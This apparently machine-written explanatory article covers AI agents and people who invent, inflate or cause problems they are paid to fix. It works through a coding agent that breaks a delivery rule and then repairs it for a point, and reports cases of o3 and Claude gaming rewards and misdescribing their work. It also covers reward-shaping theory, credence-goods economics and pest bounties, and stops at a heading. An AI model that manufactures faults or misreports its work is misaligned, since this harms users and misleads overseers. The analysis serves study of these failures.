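# Agents that invent or cause the problems they are rewarded for solving

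## What it means to invent or cause a problem for reward

A manufactured problem is one that an agent invents, exaggerates or causes and is then rewarded for reporting or solving. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. Anyone paid for each repair or report gains from a steady supply of problems, and may be able to add to that supply. Companies create this incentive, for example, when they pay outsiders to report security flaws. The incentive now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI programs both look for and fix faults in software, often with the same access to the code for both jobs.

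### A point for every issue

Suppose a coding agent, an AI program that reads and edits software with little supervision, is working on the code for an online shop. The code is kept in a repository, which stores every past version of every file. Each change is saved there as a commit, with a date and its author's name. Anyone who notices a fault can open an issue, a short note describing what goes wrong. Someone then writes a patch, the few changed lines that fix the fault, and closes the issue. A test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer, warns when a change breaks something.

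The shop's owners want better code. Since that is hard to measure, they give the agent one point for each serious fault whose issue it opens and later closes. The agent can earn the point by finding and fixing real faults, but it can also earn it as follows.

An agent reports that the checkout crashes when a customer's basket is empty, but a check a few lines earlier already rejects empty baskets. The agent adds a redundant check and closes the issue. This is an *invented problem*, meaning a reported problem that does not exist.

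An *inflated problem* is a real but minor problem that an agent reports as serious. For example, an agent might find a misspelt word in a message that hardly any customers see, and report it as a serious failure of the payment page. The misspelling is real and the patch corrects it, but the owners would have given no points for the fix if the agent had described the problem accurately.

The last way takes longer, because the agent first causes a real problem, called an *induced problem*, and then fixes it. The shop delivers free on orders of 50 euros or more. On Monday, while tidying some code, the agent commits a change from "at least 50" to "more than 50", so customers who spend exactly 50 euros start to pay for delivery. No test tries an order of exactly 50 euros. On Wednesday the agent opens an issue about the wrong charge, restores the old line and collects its point. The code is now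 the same as it was before Monday's change, but some customers have paid a charge they did not owe.

### Rewards and reward hacking

The point in this example is a reward, a number that stands for how well the agent has done. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, the agent acts and receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for putting a mug in the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The procedure uses only the reward, so anything the designer intended but left out of it has no influence on what the robot learns.

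Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the designer intended. In the standard example in *ImpossibleBench*, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, which interferes with how its work is graded. An agent can also leave the grading alone and create problems to solve. This is harder to notice because every entry in the record looks like a completed job.

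*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a numerical example of the mismatch. A robot can clean the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen, which the owner values at 1, 1.5 and 3. For simplicity, the owner sets a reward of 1 for each room. The robot then earns 2 for cleaning the attic and the bedroom and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, although the owner would rather have the kitchen clean (3 against 2.5). If the kitchen is worth only 2, the simplified reward no longer reverses the owner's preference and does no harm. A crude measure can therefore be good enough, provided that a higher score never goes with a worse result. A reward for each closed issue fails that test badly, because the number of issues, unlike the number of rooms in a house, isn't fixed, and the agent can add to it for as long as it runs.

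An agent can misbehave in this way without receiving a reward at the time. The testing organisation METR points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score; its behaviour is evidence of what earlier training reinforced. A coding agent that a company has bought usually receives no reward either, but it may still file needless issues if training rewarded it for doing so.

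### The robot that brings in dirt

The worry is at least three decades old. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) discuss a robot that vacuums floors. One might judge it by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that a clever agent would then carry in a load of dirt every morning, clean it up quickly and score well. People might choose this measure anyway, they add, because weighing the dirt is easier than finding out how clean the floor is.

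In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the robot repeatedly dumps the dirt it has just collected and cleans it up again. The remedy given there is to reward a clean floor instead, for instance with one point for each clean square at each time step. Suppose the floor has two squares, both clean at the start, and the robot runs for 1,000 steps. A robot that alternates between dumping dirt and removing it collects 500 loads, while a robot that stands still collects none. If clean squares are rewarded instead, the idle robot gets 2,000 points and the dumping robot gets 1,500, because one square is dirty half the time.

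*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the example into research on AI accidents. It describes a robot that earns reward for cleaning messes and "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". It also describes a robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and simply closes its eyes. Rewarding an agent for each problem it solves encourages it to find or create too many, while rewarding it for the absence of visible problems encourages it to notice too few. A designer who switches from one rule to the other therefore only replaces one failure with its opposite.

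These robots were thought experiments, but trained systems have since done related things, mostly in games. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that steered a racing boat and earned points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game renewed those targets automatically. A case that Dharna and colleagues collected from the researcher Mikayel Samvelyan is closer to the cleaning robot. Agents in the battle game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that recover over time. When the agents could have destroyed such a unit, they learned to hold back, let the shield recover, and damage it again. This is not quite an induced problem, because the agents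 did not create the enemy, but they kept a problem going because it earned them more reward each time it returned, and no one had programmed them to do so.

### Why the three forms need separate names

Each form leaves different traces. Behind an invented problem there is only a report. Someone who takes the unpatched code and follows the steps in the issue sees the checkout behave correctly, and that usually settles it. (Usually, because some real faults appear only under rare conditions, and a failed attempt to see one is not proof that it is absent.)

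The same exercise doesn't help the owners detect an inflated problem. They follow the steps and see exactly the misspelling that the issue describes. The issue is wrong only in calling the misspelling serious, and to discover that, someone has to judge how many customers see the message and what any of them could lose by it.

An induced problem gets through both checks. The delivery charge really is wrong, it costs customers money, and a demonstration will work every time. The evidence that the agent caused the fault is in the repository's history, where Monday's commit carries the agent's name and the version before it lacks the fault. An owner who requires a working demonstration for every report will therefore catch most invented problems but not induced ones. An agent that can read the code but not change it can still invent and inflate problems, but it lacks the most direct way to induce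 them.

Invented problems mostly waste the time of the people who read about them, inflated problems take priority over more important work, and induced problems affect the software's users. A single report can combine these forms, as when an agent breaks something small and then describes it as a disaster.

### Intent, error and selection

None of this shows why the agent did it. The agent that made the false report about the empty basket may have had the information to tell that it was false, it may have misread the code, or training may have favoured agents that report a lot. The same three explanations could apply to the induced problem. The agent still earns its point even if Monday's commit was a mistake and it made Wednesday's repair in good faith.

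Deliberate gaming here means that an agent has information that a problem is false, trivial or of its own making, and presents it as genuine anyway. The term does not imply feelings or malice. The best evidence that AI models can game a reward deliberately comes from other kinds of cheating. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program, and o3 wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed. When METR then asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its conduct matched the user's wishes. The boat agent of 2016 had no information about what a race is for, so it could not have gamed its reward deliberately.

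METR also varied the instructions on one task, with 20 runs for each wording. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), o3 planned a hack in 80 percent of runs under the original wording, 80 percent when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. If o3 had merely misunderstood the task, a plain statement of the user's wishes should have reduced the hacking, so these results are evidence against honest error. They do not establish that o3 planned to deceive, because a habit reinforced by training would look much the same.

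A record of what an agent did is firmer evidence than the agent's own account of its motives. In the blog post *My AI Hacked Its Reward System*, a developer describes having Anthropic's Claude build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The stated reward was the share of tests that passed. With seven hard tests still failing, Claude put them aside and added easy ones, which brought the count to 341 of 348, or 98 percent. When asked why, it answered that more tests gave better coverage of the language. When told to look at the numbers again, it agreed that it had been gaming the reward. This second answer followed a pointed hint and may be no truer than the first.

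Honest errors can arise without a bad incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a language model can produce plausible falsehoods even if the text it learned from contains no errors, because some facts follow no pattern from which it could infer them. Scoring then affects how many of these errors reach the reader. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The paper compares a model that admits uncertainty with an otherwise similar model that always guesses, and the guesser scores higher under this rule. The same arithmetic applies to fault reports. If a real fault earns one point, false reports carry no penalty, and a suspected fault has a 10 percent chance of being real, then reporting it earns a tenth of a point on average, while staying silent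 earns nothing. An agent trained on that rule will report nearly everything it suspects, and will sound sure of it if confident reports score better. Whether such a report still counts as honest is debatable, because the border between error and gaming is not sharp.

Selection works on a population of agents, or on successive versions of one. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models competing laboratories in which no scientist ever cheats. Some laboratories use methods that yield more publications, and others copy the methods of those that publish most. Careless methods spread, and so do false findings. The model concerns people, but the same conditions can easily arise with agents. A company that tries ten coding agents, keeps the one that closes the most issues and copies its settings will end up with the agent that reports issues most readily, even if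 none of the ten ever reported an issue that its own evidence contradicted. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect within a single model, because it strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score well. Rogero recounts how OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" manner, using a reward that turned out to favour mentions of goblins. Later models learned from its output, and several became fixated on goblins, which nobody had wanted.

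So one reward rule can lead to the same false report by any of these routes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training shapes the motives of AI systems, points out that identical behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour in use, depending on what motivated it. For example, an agent that misreads code should make fewer false reports as it gets better at reading code, while one that games the count may get better at hiding it.

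### Faults that someone asked for

Breaking software on purpose is often legitimate. Engineers plant faults in a copy of a program to check whether the test suite catches them, and researchers train models to insert bugs so that the models can practise repairs, as in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025). The altered line of code may be identical to the one in the online shop, but here the person paying asked for the fault and knows it is artificial, whereas the shop's owners thought they were paying for a discovery. Permission covers only what the person asked for. If the owners tell the agent to plant ten faults in a test copy, and it leaves one of them in the live shop and reports it a week later as a discovery, that fault is an induced problem.

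## Theory: when paying for repairs pays for damage

Whether an agent gains by manufacturing a problem depends on the payment, the cost of the work and the chance that someone notices. The arithmetic is simple, but it differs for induced, invented and inflated problems. Economists have long studied inflated problems in the work of mechanics and doctors.

### The break-and-fix loop

In the online shop, the agent changed the free-delivery rule on Monday and collected a point on Wednesday for changing it back. Let r be the reward for a repair, c the cost of making the repair, and k the cost of causing the fault. With probability q the owners trace the fault to the agent, which then loses F (including the reward, if the owners take it back). One round of breaking and fixing gains the agent r − c − k − qF on average, so the loop pays when

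r > c + k + qF.

Suppose a repair earns an agent 100 dollars and costs it 20 dollars in computing and labour. Planting a fault costs another 5 dollars, and the owners catch one planted fault in ten and fine the agent 200 dollars for it. The agent's costs, including the average fine, come to 45 dollars per planted fault, so it gains 55 dollars on average each time. To make this unprofitable, the owners would have to catch more than 37.5 percent of planted faults or raise the fine above 750 dollars.

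The inequality does not include the harm to customers, so a planted fault that costs them 10,000 dollars is as profitable as one that costs them nothing. If the owners pay more for serious faults, which seems sensible when the faults are real, the more harmful fault becomes more profitable to plant.

The agent could also look for a real fault. If finding one costs s, honest work gains r − s − c. An agent with time for only one job gains more by planting a fault whenever s is greater than k + qF, which is 25 dollars here. The incentive to cause damage therefore grows as the software improves, because the remaining faults are harder to find. A real fault in neglected code might cost 10 dollars to find, so honest work gains more there, but planting gains more once the agent has repaired the easy faults and the next one costs 60 dollars to find.

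The breaking cost k can be negative, because careful work takes longer than careless work. An agent that skips a check saves effort now and may be rewarded for another repair later, so a reward for repairs encourages carelessness as well as sabotage.

The inequality treats each round separately, which suits some agents better than others. If one planted fault in ten is discovered, an agent that repeats the loop ten times has a 35 percent chance of never being caught. If being caught would also lose a repair firm a contract worth 5,000 dollars in future profit, F is 5,200 dollars and the loop loses money. A coding agent with no future earnings faces no such deterrent, and a fine that its operator pays changes its behaviour only if the operator retrains, restricts or replaces it. A trained agent also does not need to calculate whether the loop is profitable, because it may find the loop by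 trial and error, like the StarCraft agents that let an enemy's shield recover. The inequality shows which behaviour the reward favours, but it does not predict whether a particular agent will find that behaviour.

### Charging for damage as well as paying for repair

An obvious fix is to penalize an agent for causing a fault by as much as the owners reward it for removing one. Researchers in reinforcement learning arrived at this idea through a similar problem. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm, who were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

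Klassen gives a simple numerical example of the case. Every step loses the rider 1 point, and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the rider can gain a point by going forward and back, without ever reaching the goal. If a step back also carries a 3-point penalty, each round trip loses 2 points, the same as it would without the bonus.

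Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, gives each state s of the world a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An extra reward of this form never changes which policy (way of choosing actions) is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added bonus may make a worse policy rank best unless the designer knows more about the task.

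For repairs, let Φ be the negative of the number of faults in the code, and suppose the code starts with none. Without discounting (γ = 1), planting a fault lowers Φ from 0 to −1 and gives the agent a reward of −1. Repairing it raises Φ back to 0 and gives a reward of +1. These rewards cancel, and the agent still loses c and k.

Discounting changes the reward at each step, but planting and repairing a fault still earns no more than doing nothing. With γ = 0.99, planting the fault earns 0.99 × (−1) − 0 = −0.99. Repairing it one step later earns 0.99 × 0 − (−1) = 1, which is worth 0.99 when discounted to the start, so the total is again zero. An agent that leaves the fault in place for a while receives 0.01 for each step it waits, but the delay reduces the value of the later repair by the same total. If the code already has five faults, planting and repairing a sixth earns about 0.10, the same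 as doing nothing for two steps. According to *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the original motive for shaping was that it leaves the total reward around a loop unchanged.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the conditions for this guarantee. In a task that never ends, the potential must stay within fixed limits. In a task that ends, the final potential must not depend on the agent's last action, and designers usually set it to zero. The extra reward then changes every policy's total by the same amount, the negative of the potential at the starting state (−Φ).

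If every policy receives the same extra total, the shaping reward alone gives the agent no reason to repair anything. It has to supplement a reward for the task itself, such as a reward for each day on which the shop charges its customers correctly. The shaping reward also preserves whatever the task reward favoured, including its flaws. If the owners keep the point for each closed issue and add the shaping reward on top, the agent still earns a point each time it goes round the loop, so they have to drop that point. A simpler scheme uses no discount and calculates the total at the end of the month without resetting the potential to zero. If the code had five faults at the start and has two at the end, the agent earns 3, however many it planted and repaired in between.

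Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both kinds of bonus on agents that learn to cross small grid mazes. One bonus rewarded every step nearer to the goal and did not penalize steps away, just as a point for each closed issue rewards a fall in the number of faults and ignores a rise. In 20 training runs, no agent learned the task, and nearly all the final test episodes ended in loops. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares could earn about as much reward as reaching the goal. When they used the same distance measure in a potential-based bonus, agents on the easier maze reached the goal in 97 percent of final tests.

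The proper form also caused problems during training. In a maze with lava, touching the lava ended the run and reset the potential to zero, which wiped out the agent's remaining distance and gave it a bonus on that step. Dying never earned more total bonus than reaching the goal, but early in training, agents with the straight-line distance bonus died in 53 percent of episodes, against 23 percent for agents without a bonus. A maintenance agent that could end its job by deleting the repository would get the same kind of bonus for all the faults still open. In another setting, 3 of 10 agents got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small bonus for waiting was the cause and reversed its sign, but 2 of 10 still failed, so the cause remains unknown. The theorem identifies the best policy but does not guarantee that training will reach it or that the agent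 will do no damage on the way.

### Known faults and real faults

All this assumes that someone can count the faults. The shop's owners can count only the faults they know about, and they would not need an agent to look for faults if they already knew about all of them. The table shows what the agent earns under the contract without discounting, before subtracting the cost of its work.

| What the agent does | Φ counts every fault | Φ counts only known faults | Φ counts only known faults, and each discovery earns 1 |
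|---|---|---|---|
| Finds, reports and repairs a real fault | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Secretly plants a fault, then reports and repairs it | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Reports a fault that does not exist, then closes the issue | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Nobody has a count of every fault, but if Φ were that count, the score would be right in all three cases. Finding a fault would leave the score unchanged, repairing one would add a point, and planting one would subtract a point.

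If Φ counts only known faults, reporting a real one lowers the score by 1 and repairing it raises the score by 1, so the agent gains nothing for the time it spent searching and repairing. It can still earn points by repairing faults that were already on the list when it arrived, but it does best if it never looks for more, like the cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes.

The owners can restore the motive to search by rewarding discovery, but this also rewards planted and imaginary faults. Rewarding each fault only once is a limited remedy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that a one-time bonus stops an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly but can still change which course of action it prefers. An agent could plant a different fault each week and collect a new bonus each time. To tell whether an agent found a fault or planted it, the owners need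 the repository's history, which a count of open issues doesn't include.

### The arithmetic of speculative reports

An agent can also earn a discovery payment without damaging anything, by reporting whatever might turn out to be a fault. Suppose a company pays a bounty B for each real security flaw, and an agent has a hunch that is right with probability p. Writing the report costs c, and the company charges F for each report that proves false. The agent's expected gain is

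pB − c − (1 − p)F.

Suppose a bounty is 500 dollars, a hunch has a 2 percent chance of being right, and there is no charge for false reports. Reporting the hunch earns 10 dollars on average. Someone who spends 50 dollars' worth of time on the report loses 40 dollars on average, while a program that writes it for 1 dollar gains 9, even if the program is as honest as the person. Without a charge, a report is profitable on average whenever its chance of being right, p, is greater than the cost of writing it divided by the bounty, c/B. Reducing the writing cost from 50 dollars to 1 dollar lowers that threshold from 10 percent to 0.2 percent.

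A thousand such reports, produced at 1 dollar each, contain about 20 real flaws and 980 false ones, and the agent makes a net gain of 9,000 dollars. If the company spends 30 dollars checking each report, it pays 30,000 dollars for checking and 10,000 in bounties, or 2,000 dollars for each real flaw. The agent's calculation omits the cost of checking, just as it omitted the harm to customers in the break-and-fix loop.

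A charge of F dollars for each false report eliminates the agent's 9-dollar gain when 0.98F equals 9, or when F is about 9.18 dollars. This charge hardly affects a reporter with good evidence. Someone with a 50 percent chance of being right still expects to gain about 244 dollars. In general, a report pays when p, the chance of being right, is greater than (c + F)/(B + F). If the company charged the full 30 dollars that a check costs, an agent would need at least a 5.8 percent chance of being right.

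A higher threshold also keeps out the 20 real flaws, so it isn't always better. A company that would lose a million dollars through one of them might gladly pay 2,000 dollars to learn of it. The right charge depends on both the cost of a missed flaw and the number of false reports.

The calculation assumes that whoever checks the reports never makes a mistake. If the checker wrongly accepts one false report in a hundred, then without a charge the agent's gain rises from 9 dollars to 13.90, because some of its worthless reports earn the full bounty. If the checker wrongly rejects real flaws, honest reporters pay a charge for correct reports. The company must also be able to collect the charges, which is hard if a reporter can abandon an account that owes money and open a new one.

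For the charge to deter false reports, the agent must also have a fair idea of p. An agent that estimates its chance at 50 percent when the true figure is 2 percent will keep filing false reports and losing money until it learns from its losses or someone notices the bill.

Even a charge that stops agents from inventing problems doesn't stop them from causing real ones. An agent that planted a flaw has p = 1, so the charge never applies and its report earns 500 dollars less the cost of planting the flaw and writing the report. The charge also doesn't apply when an agent reports a real but trivial flaw as a disaster.

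### When the seller makes the diagnosis

An agent can inflate a problem most easily when it both diagnoses the problem and sells the cure. Economists call such a service a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car that has stopped working. It may need oil or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A new engine gets the car going in both cases, so a customer who gets one never learns whether oil would have been enough.

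The seller can cheat in three ways. *Overtreatment* is supplying a new engine when the car needed oil, and *undertreatment* is supplying oil when the car needed an engine. *Overcharging* is supplying oil but billing for an engine. The seller exaggerates the problem in both overtreatment and overcharging, but only overtreatment involves unnecessary work.

Researchers usually study these choices using example numbers from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). Half of all customers have a big problem and half have a small one. The big treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while the small treatment costs 2 and solves only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and an unsolved one is worth nothing. A customer who stays away gets an outside option worth 1.6. The seller posts two prices, and the customer decides whether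 to come in. If the customer does, the seller then diagnoses the problem, which is free and always correct.

If the customer can see which treatment the seller performs, the seller must charge the price for that treatment. The seller's incentives then depend on each treatment's margin, the difference between its price and its cost.

| Price of small and big treatment | Margins | Treatment the seller performs | Customer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
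|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | Always the big one | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | The one the customer needs | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 0 | Always the small one | 2 | 1 | 3 |

At prices of 3 and 8, the seller earns 1 on a small treatment and 2 on a big one, so it tells every customer that the problem is big. Customers may foresee this and still come in, because paying 8 for a guaranteed repair worth 10 leaves them with 2, which is better than 1.6. Half of them receive the big treatment, which costs the seller 6, when the small one, which costs 2, would have fixed the problem. This wastes an average of 2 per customer.

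Lowering the price of the big treatment to 7 makes both margins 1, so the seller earns nothing extra by lying in either direction. If that price falls to 6, the big treatment earns no margin, so the seller performs the small one on everybody and leaves half the customers with a car that doesn't work. To remove the incentive to lie, the gap between the prices has to match the gap between the costs, which is 4 here.

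Sellers may choose such prices without any regulator. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), which runs this market with AI agents, first works out what self-interested sellers should do when they compete. Equal margins at prices of 3 and 7 leave the customer with 5. A seller planning to overtreat could offer at most 3, and one planning to undertreat at most 2, so informed customers would go elsewhere. Even a seller without competitors does better with equal margins. At prices of 6 and 10, the average customer keeps 2 and comes in, and the seller earns 4, twice what overtreatment at a price of 8 would bring.

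### What verifiability and liability rule out

Verifiability is the assumption that customers can see which treatment they received. It rules out overcharging, because a seller who supplied oil cannot bill for an engine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention the common advice to ask a mechanic for the replaced part. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who knows enough about cars may also see whether it was broken. Verifiability alone still allows overtreatment and undertreatment, but the equal margins remove the motive for them.

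Under *liability*, the seller must solve the problem and so cannot supply the small treatment when the customer needs the big one. This rules out undertreatment but permits overtreatment and overcharging. If customers cannot see the work, a dishonest seller will prefer overcharging. At a big price of 8, the seller earns 6 by performing the small treatment and billing for the big one, but only 2 by performing the big one. Customers then receive the right treatment but a false diagnosis. Competition limits what this costs them by pushing the big price down to 5, the average cost of 4 plus a margin of 1.

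With neither rule, the seller gives every customer the small treatment and charges for the big one. Customers then have a 50 percent chance of a working car, which is worth 5 on average, so they will pay 3 but not 4. At a price of 3, the seller earns 1. In the 2011 setup, a seller who stays out of the market also gets 1.6, so no trade takes place when each customer can deal with only one seller.

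Software offers something close to both protections. The owners of the online shop can read the patch and run tests to see whether the fault is gone. An unnecessary patch can still pass both review and testing, as the redundant check for empty baskets did.

In theory, verifiability and liability work equally well, but they did not in a laboratory experiment. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play a market game for real money. Liability raised trade and efficiency as expected, but verifiability made hardly any difference, largely because few sellers posted equal margins. Even at prices of 4 and 8, where the margins are equal, the rate of overtreatment was 38 percent. The model predicts honesty at equal margins only because it assumes that a seller with nothing to gain from lying will tell the truth.

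### Where the credence model fails

Equal margins also require everyone to know the costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. If a new tool cuts the cost of the big treatment from 6 to 5, prices of 3 and 7 give margins of 1 and 2, and overtreatment becomes profitable again. Their efficiency result also depends on customers being alike and accepting treatment from whoever made the diagnosis. When customers differ, a seller with market power may treat one group honestly and sell another the same treatment whatever the diagnosis. When customers can easily go elsewhere, they may pay for several diagnoses of one problem.

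Diagnosis takes no effort in the model, so the model is a poor guide to work that consists mostly of searching. If a deep flaw takes a week to find and a shallow one takes an hour, an agent paid the same margin for repairing either, and nothing for searching, has no reason to spend a week looking for the deep one.

In the standard model, a customer with an unsolved problem goes home. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lets the customer come back, and assumes that returning to the same expert is easier than finding a new one. A dishonest expert may then sell a small treatment for a big problem, wait for it to fail, and sell the big treatment on the second visit, while also selling big treatments for small problems. Equal margins don't prevent the repeat sale, because the expert earns a margin on each treatment. At the standard prices of 3 and 7, treating a big problem properly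 earns 1, while selling a useless small treatment first earns 2 in total. The expert prolongs a problem they didn't cause in order to get a second payment. In this model, customers can even become worse off as the share of honest experts rises, because they trust recommendations more and the remaining dishonest experts exploit that trust.

Inspecting the expert's advice may not help either, if the expert sets the prices. In *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, Hu and Lei (2023) study an expert who, with some probability, is forced by an inspector to report truthfully. More frequent inspection generally leaves the client no better off, because an expert with more credible advice can charge more for it. When someone else fixes the prices, equal margins and full disclosure produce the best outcomes for client and expert together. Another remedy is to divide the work. In *Credence Goods,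 Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, Bester and Dahm (2014) show that the efficient outcome is always attainable in their model if one agent diagnoses and a different one treats.

The model assumes that chance alone decides who has a problem, which is its largest omission when applied to an agent that can edit the code it repairs. If the mechanic can damage healthy cars, prices of 3 and 7 no longer keep him honest. Each extra repair brings a margin of 1, so the break-and-fix loop is profitable whenever k + qF is less than 1. Equal margins remove the motive to misdescribe a problem, but the motive to cause one depends on the size of the margin, r − c. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's original version, competition drives that margin down to zero, so the loop is no longer profitable. However, a finder who earns nothing above the cost of the repair has no reason to look for real faults.

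## Evidence from people and firms

Arithmetic can show when someone would gain by creating a problem, but not how often anyone does it. Governments, companies and patients were paying people to remove problems long before anyone used AI agents to do so, and the evidence on what those people did varies widely in quality. There is almost no evidence for the most famous story. The best evidence comes from the production records of chemical plants, which show how much waste each plant made and how much it could earn by destroying that waste.

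### Bounties on pests

In a 2001 book, the economist Horst Siebert popularised the story that British officials in Delhi paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the breeders released their snakes when the payments stopped. Economists still call this kind of failure the cobra effect. In 2025 the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, looked for evidence from the period and found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. It traced the story to an 1873 newspaper article that reported only an allegation. The Bombay Natural History Society had looked into the same rumour in 1887 and thought it "highly improbable" that anyone bred cobras in captivity. Officials in Madras did halve their bounty in 1873, but they did so because it cost too much. Somebody may still have bred a few snakes, but the story is not evidence that people respond to bounties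 in this way.

A similar story from Hanoi draws on archival records. While working through French colonial records in the 1990s, the historian Michael Vann opened a file on the destruction of animals in the city. He told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that the file held about a hundred identical forms from April to July 1902, each giving the number of rats killed in two districts. The daily count started at a few hundred, soon reached 7,000 to 14,000 on many days and passed 20,000 once, then fell to zero by the last page. Nothing in the file explained the figures, so Vann pieced together the rest from memoirs, medical records and other archives in France and Vietnam.

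Officials in Hanoi feared plague, which researchers had recently linked to rat fleas, and rats had spread through the new sewers of the French quarter. The sewer workers refused to hunt them and went on strike, so the city offered the public a few cents per rat. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), Vann explained that officials asked only for the tails because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall. After about three months, they learned that there were live rats without tails outside Hanoi. They also found that people in nearby villages were farming rats for the bounty and that traders were bringing rats in from all over northern Vietnam.

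People exploited Hanoi's bounty on rat tails in three ways. Some farmed rats, an induced problem that would not have existed without the payment. Some handed in tails from rats in distant provinces, which already existed but had never been Hanoi's problem. Others cut off a tail and let the rat go, so they collected the reward without getting rid of a rat. A tail was poor evidence because it did not show where the rat came from or whether it was dead.

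The daily forms are good evidence that people claimed the bounty on an enormous scale. Vann's research supports the claim that people bred rats for money, but nobody can say what percentage of the tails came from farmed rats. Some of the huge counts in the early weeks could simply reflect the number of rats already in the sewers.

A growing pest population does not prove fraud either. In 2007 and 2008, the US Army post at Fort Benning, Georgia, paid hunters $40 for each feral pig's tail, and the number of pigs went up. Some people reportedly bought tails from meat processors and sold them to the Army. But a detailed study attributed the growth mainly to how the hunters worked. They put out bait, which fed the pigs well, and preferred to shoot large males, whose loss hardly slows breeding. The bounty probably made the problem worse, but mostly unintentionally.

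### Credits for destroying a waste gas

The best-measured case of induced problems involves factories that make HCFC-22, a coolant for refrigerators and air conditioners. The process also creates a waste gas, HFC-23, which plants usually release into the air unless somebody requires or pays them to destroy it. By the official figure at the time, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

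The Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rewarded plants in developing countries for burning HFC-23. A plant earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. It could then sell the credit to a polluter in a richer country. Burning one tonne of HFC-23 therefore earned 11,700 credits, worth 117,000 dollars at 10 dollars each. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request by the campaign group to change the crediting rules, put the running cost of burning the gas at less than 10 cents per credit, or under 1,200 dollars per tonne of HFC-23. Carbon Market Watch (2011) reported that 19 such projects had received 288 million credits by 2011, about half of all the credits the scheme had issued.

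The scheme's designers saw the danger early. If a plant earned far more by burning the waste than it spent on burning it, it would gain by making more waste. The UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, written by an expert panel of the UN climate body, describes two caps that were meant to prevent this. The first limited the amount of coolant that counted each year to the plant's highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. The second limited the waste rate, which is the amount of HFC-23 made per tonne of coolant. A plant could claim credits only up to its lowest annual waste rate in those years, or up to 3 percent if that was lower. For a plant within both caps,

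credits = tonnes of coolant × waste rate × 11,700.

One Chinese plant, listed in the scheme as project 1105, had reported a lowest past waste rate of 1.64 percent. The table shows what a plant with that cap would earn if it made 10,000 tonnes of coolant a year, all of it eligible.

| Waste rate | HFC-23 made (tonnes) | HFC-23 that earns credits (tonnes) | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 110 | 110 | 1,287,000 |
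| 1.64% | 164 | 164 | 1,918,800 |
| 2.5% | 250 | 164 | 1,918,800 |

If the plant can run at 1.1 percent, it gains about 630,000 credits by running at 1.64 percent instead. At 10 dollars each, the credits bring in 6.3 million dollars, while burning the extra 54 tonnes of waste costs less than 65,000 dollars. China taxed this revenue at 65 percent, but the plant would still keep about 2.2 million dollars. It loses some raw material, because less of the input becomes coolant at a higher waste rate. Waste above the 1.64 percent cap earns nothing, so an operator who wants as many credits as possible will run the plant at the cap, or slightly above it to be safe.

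### What the plants did

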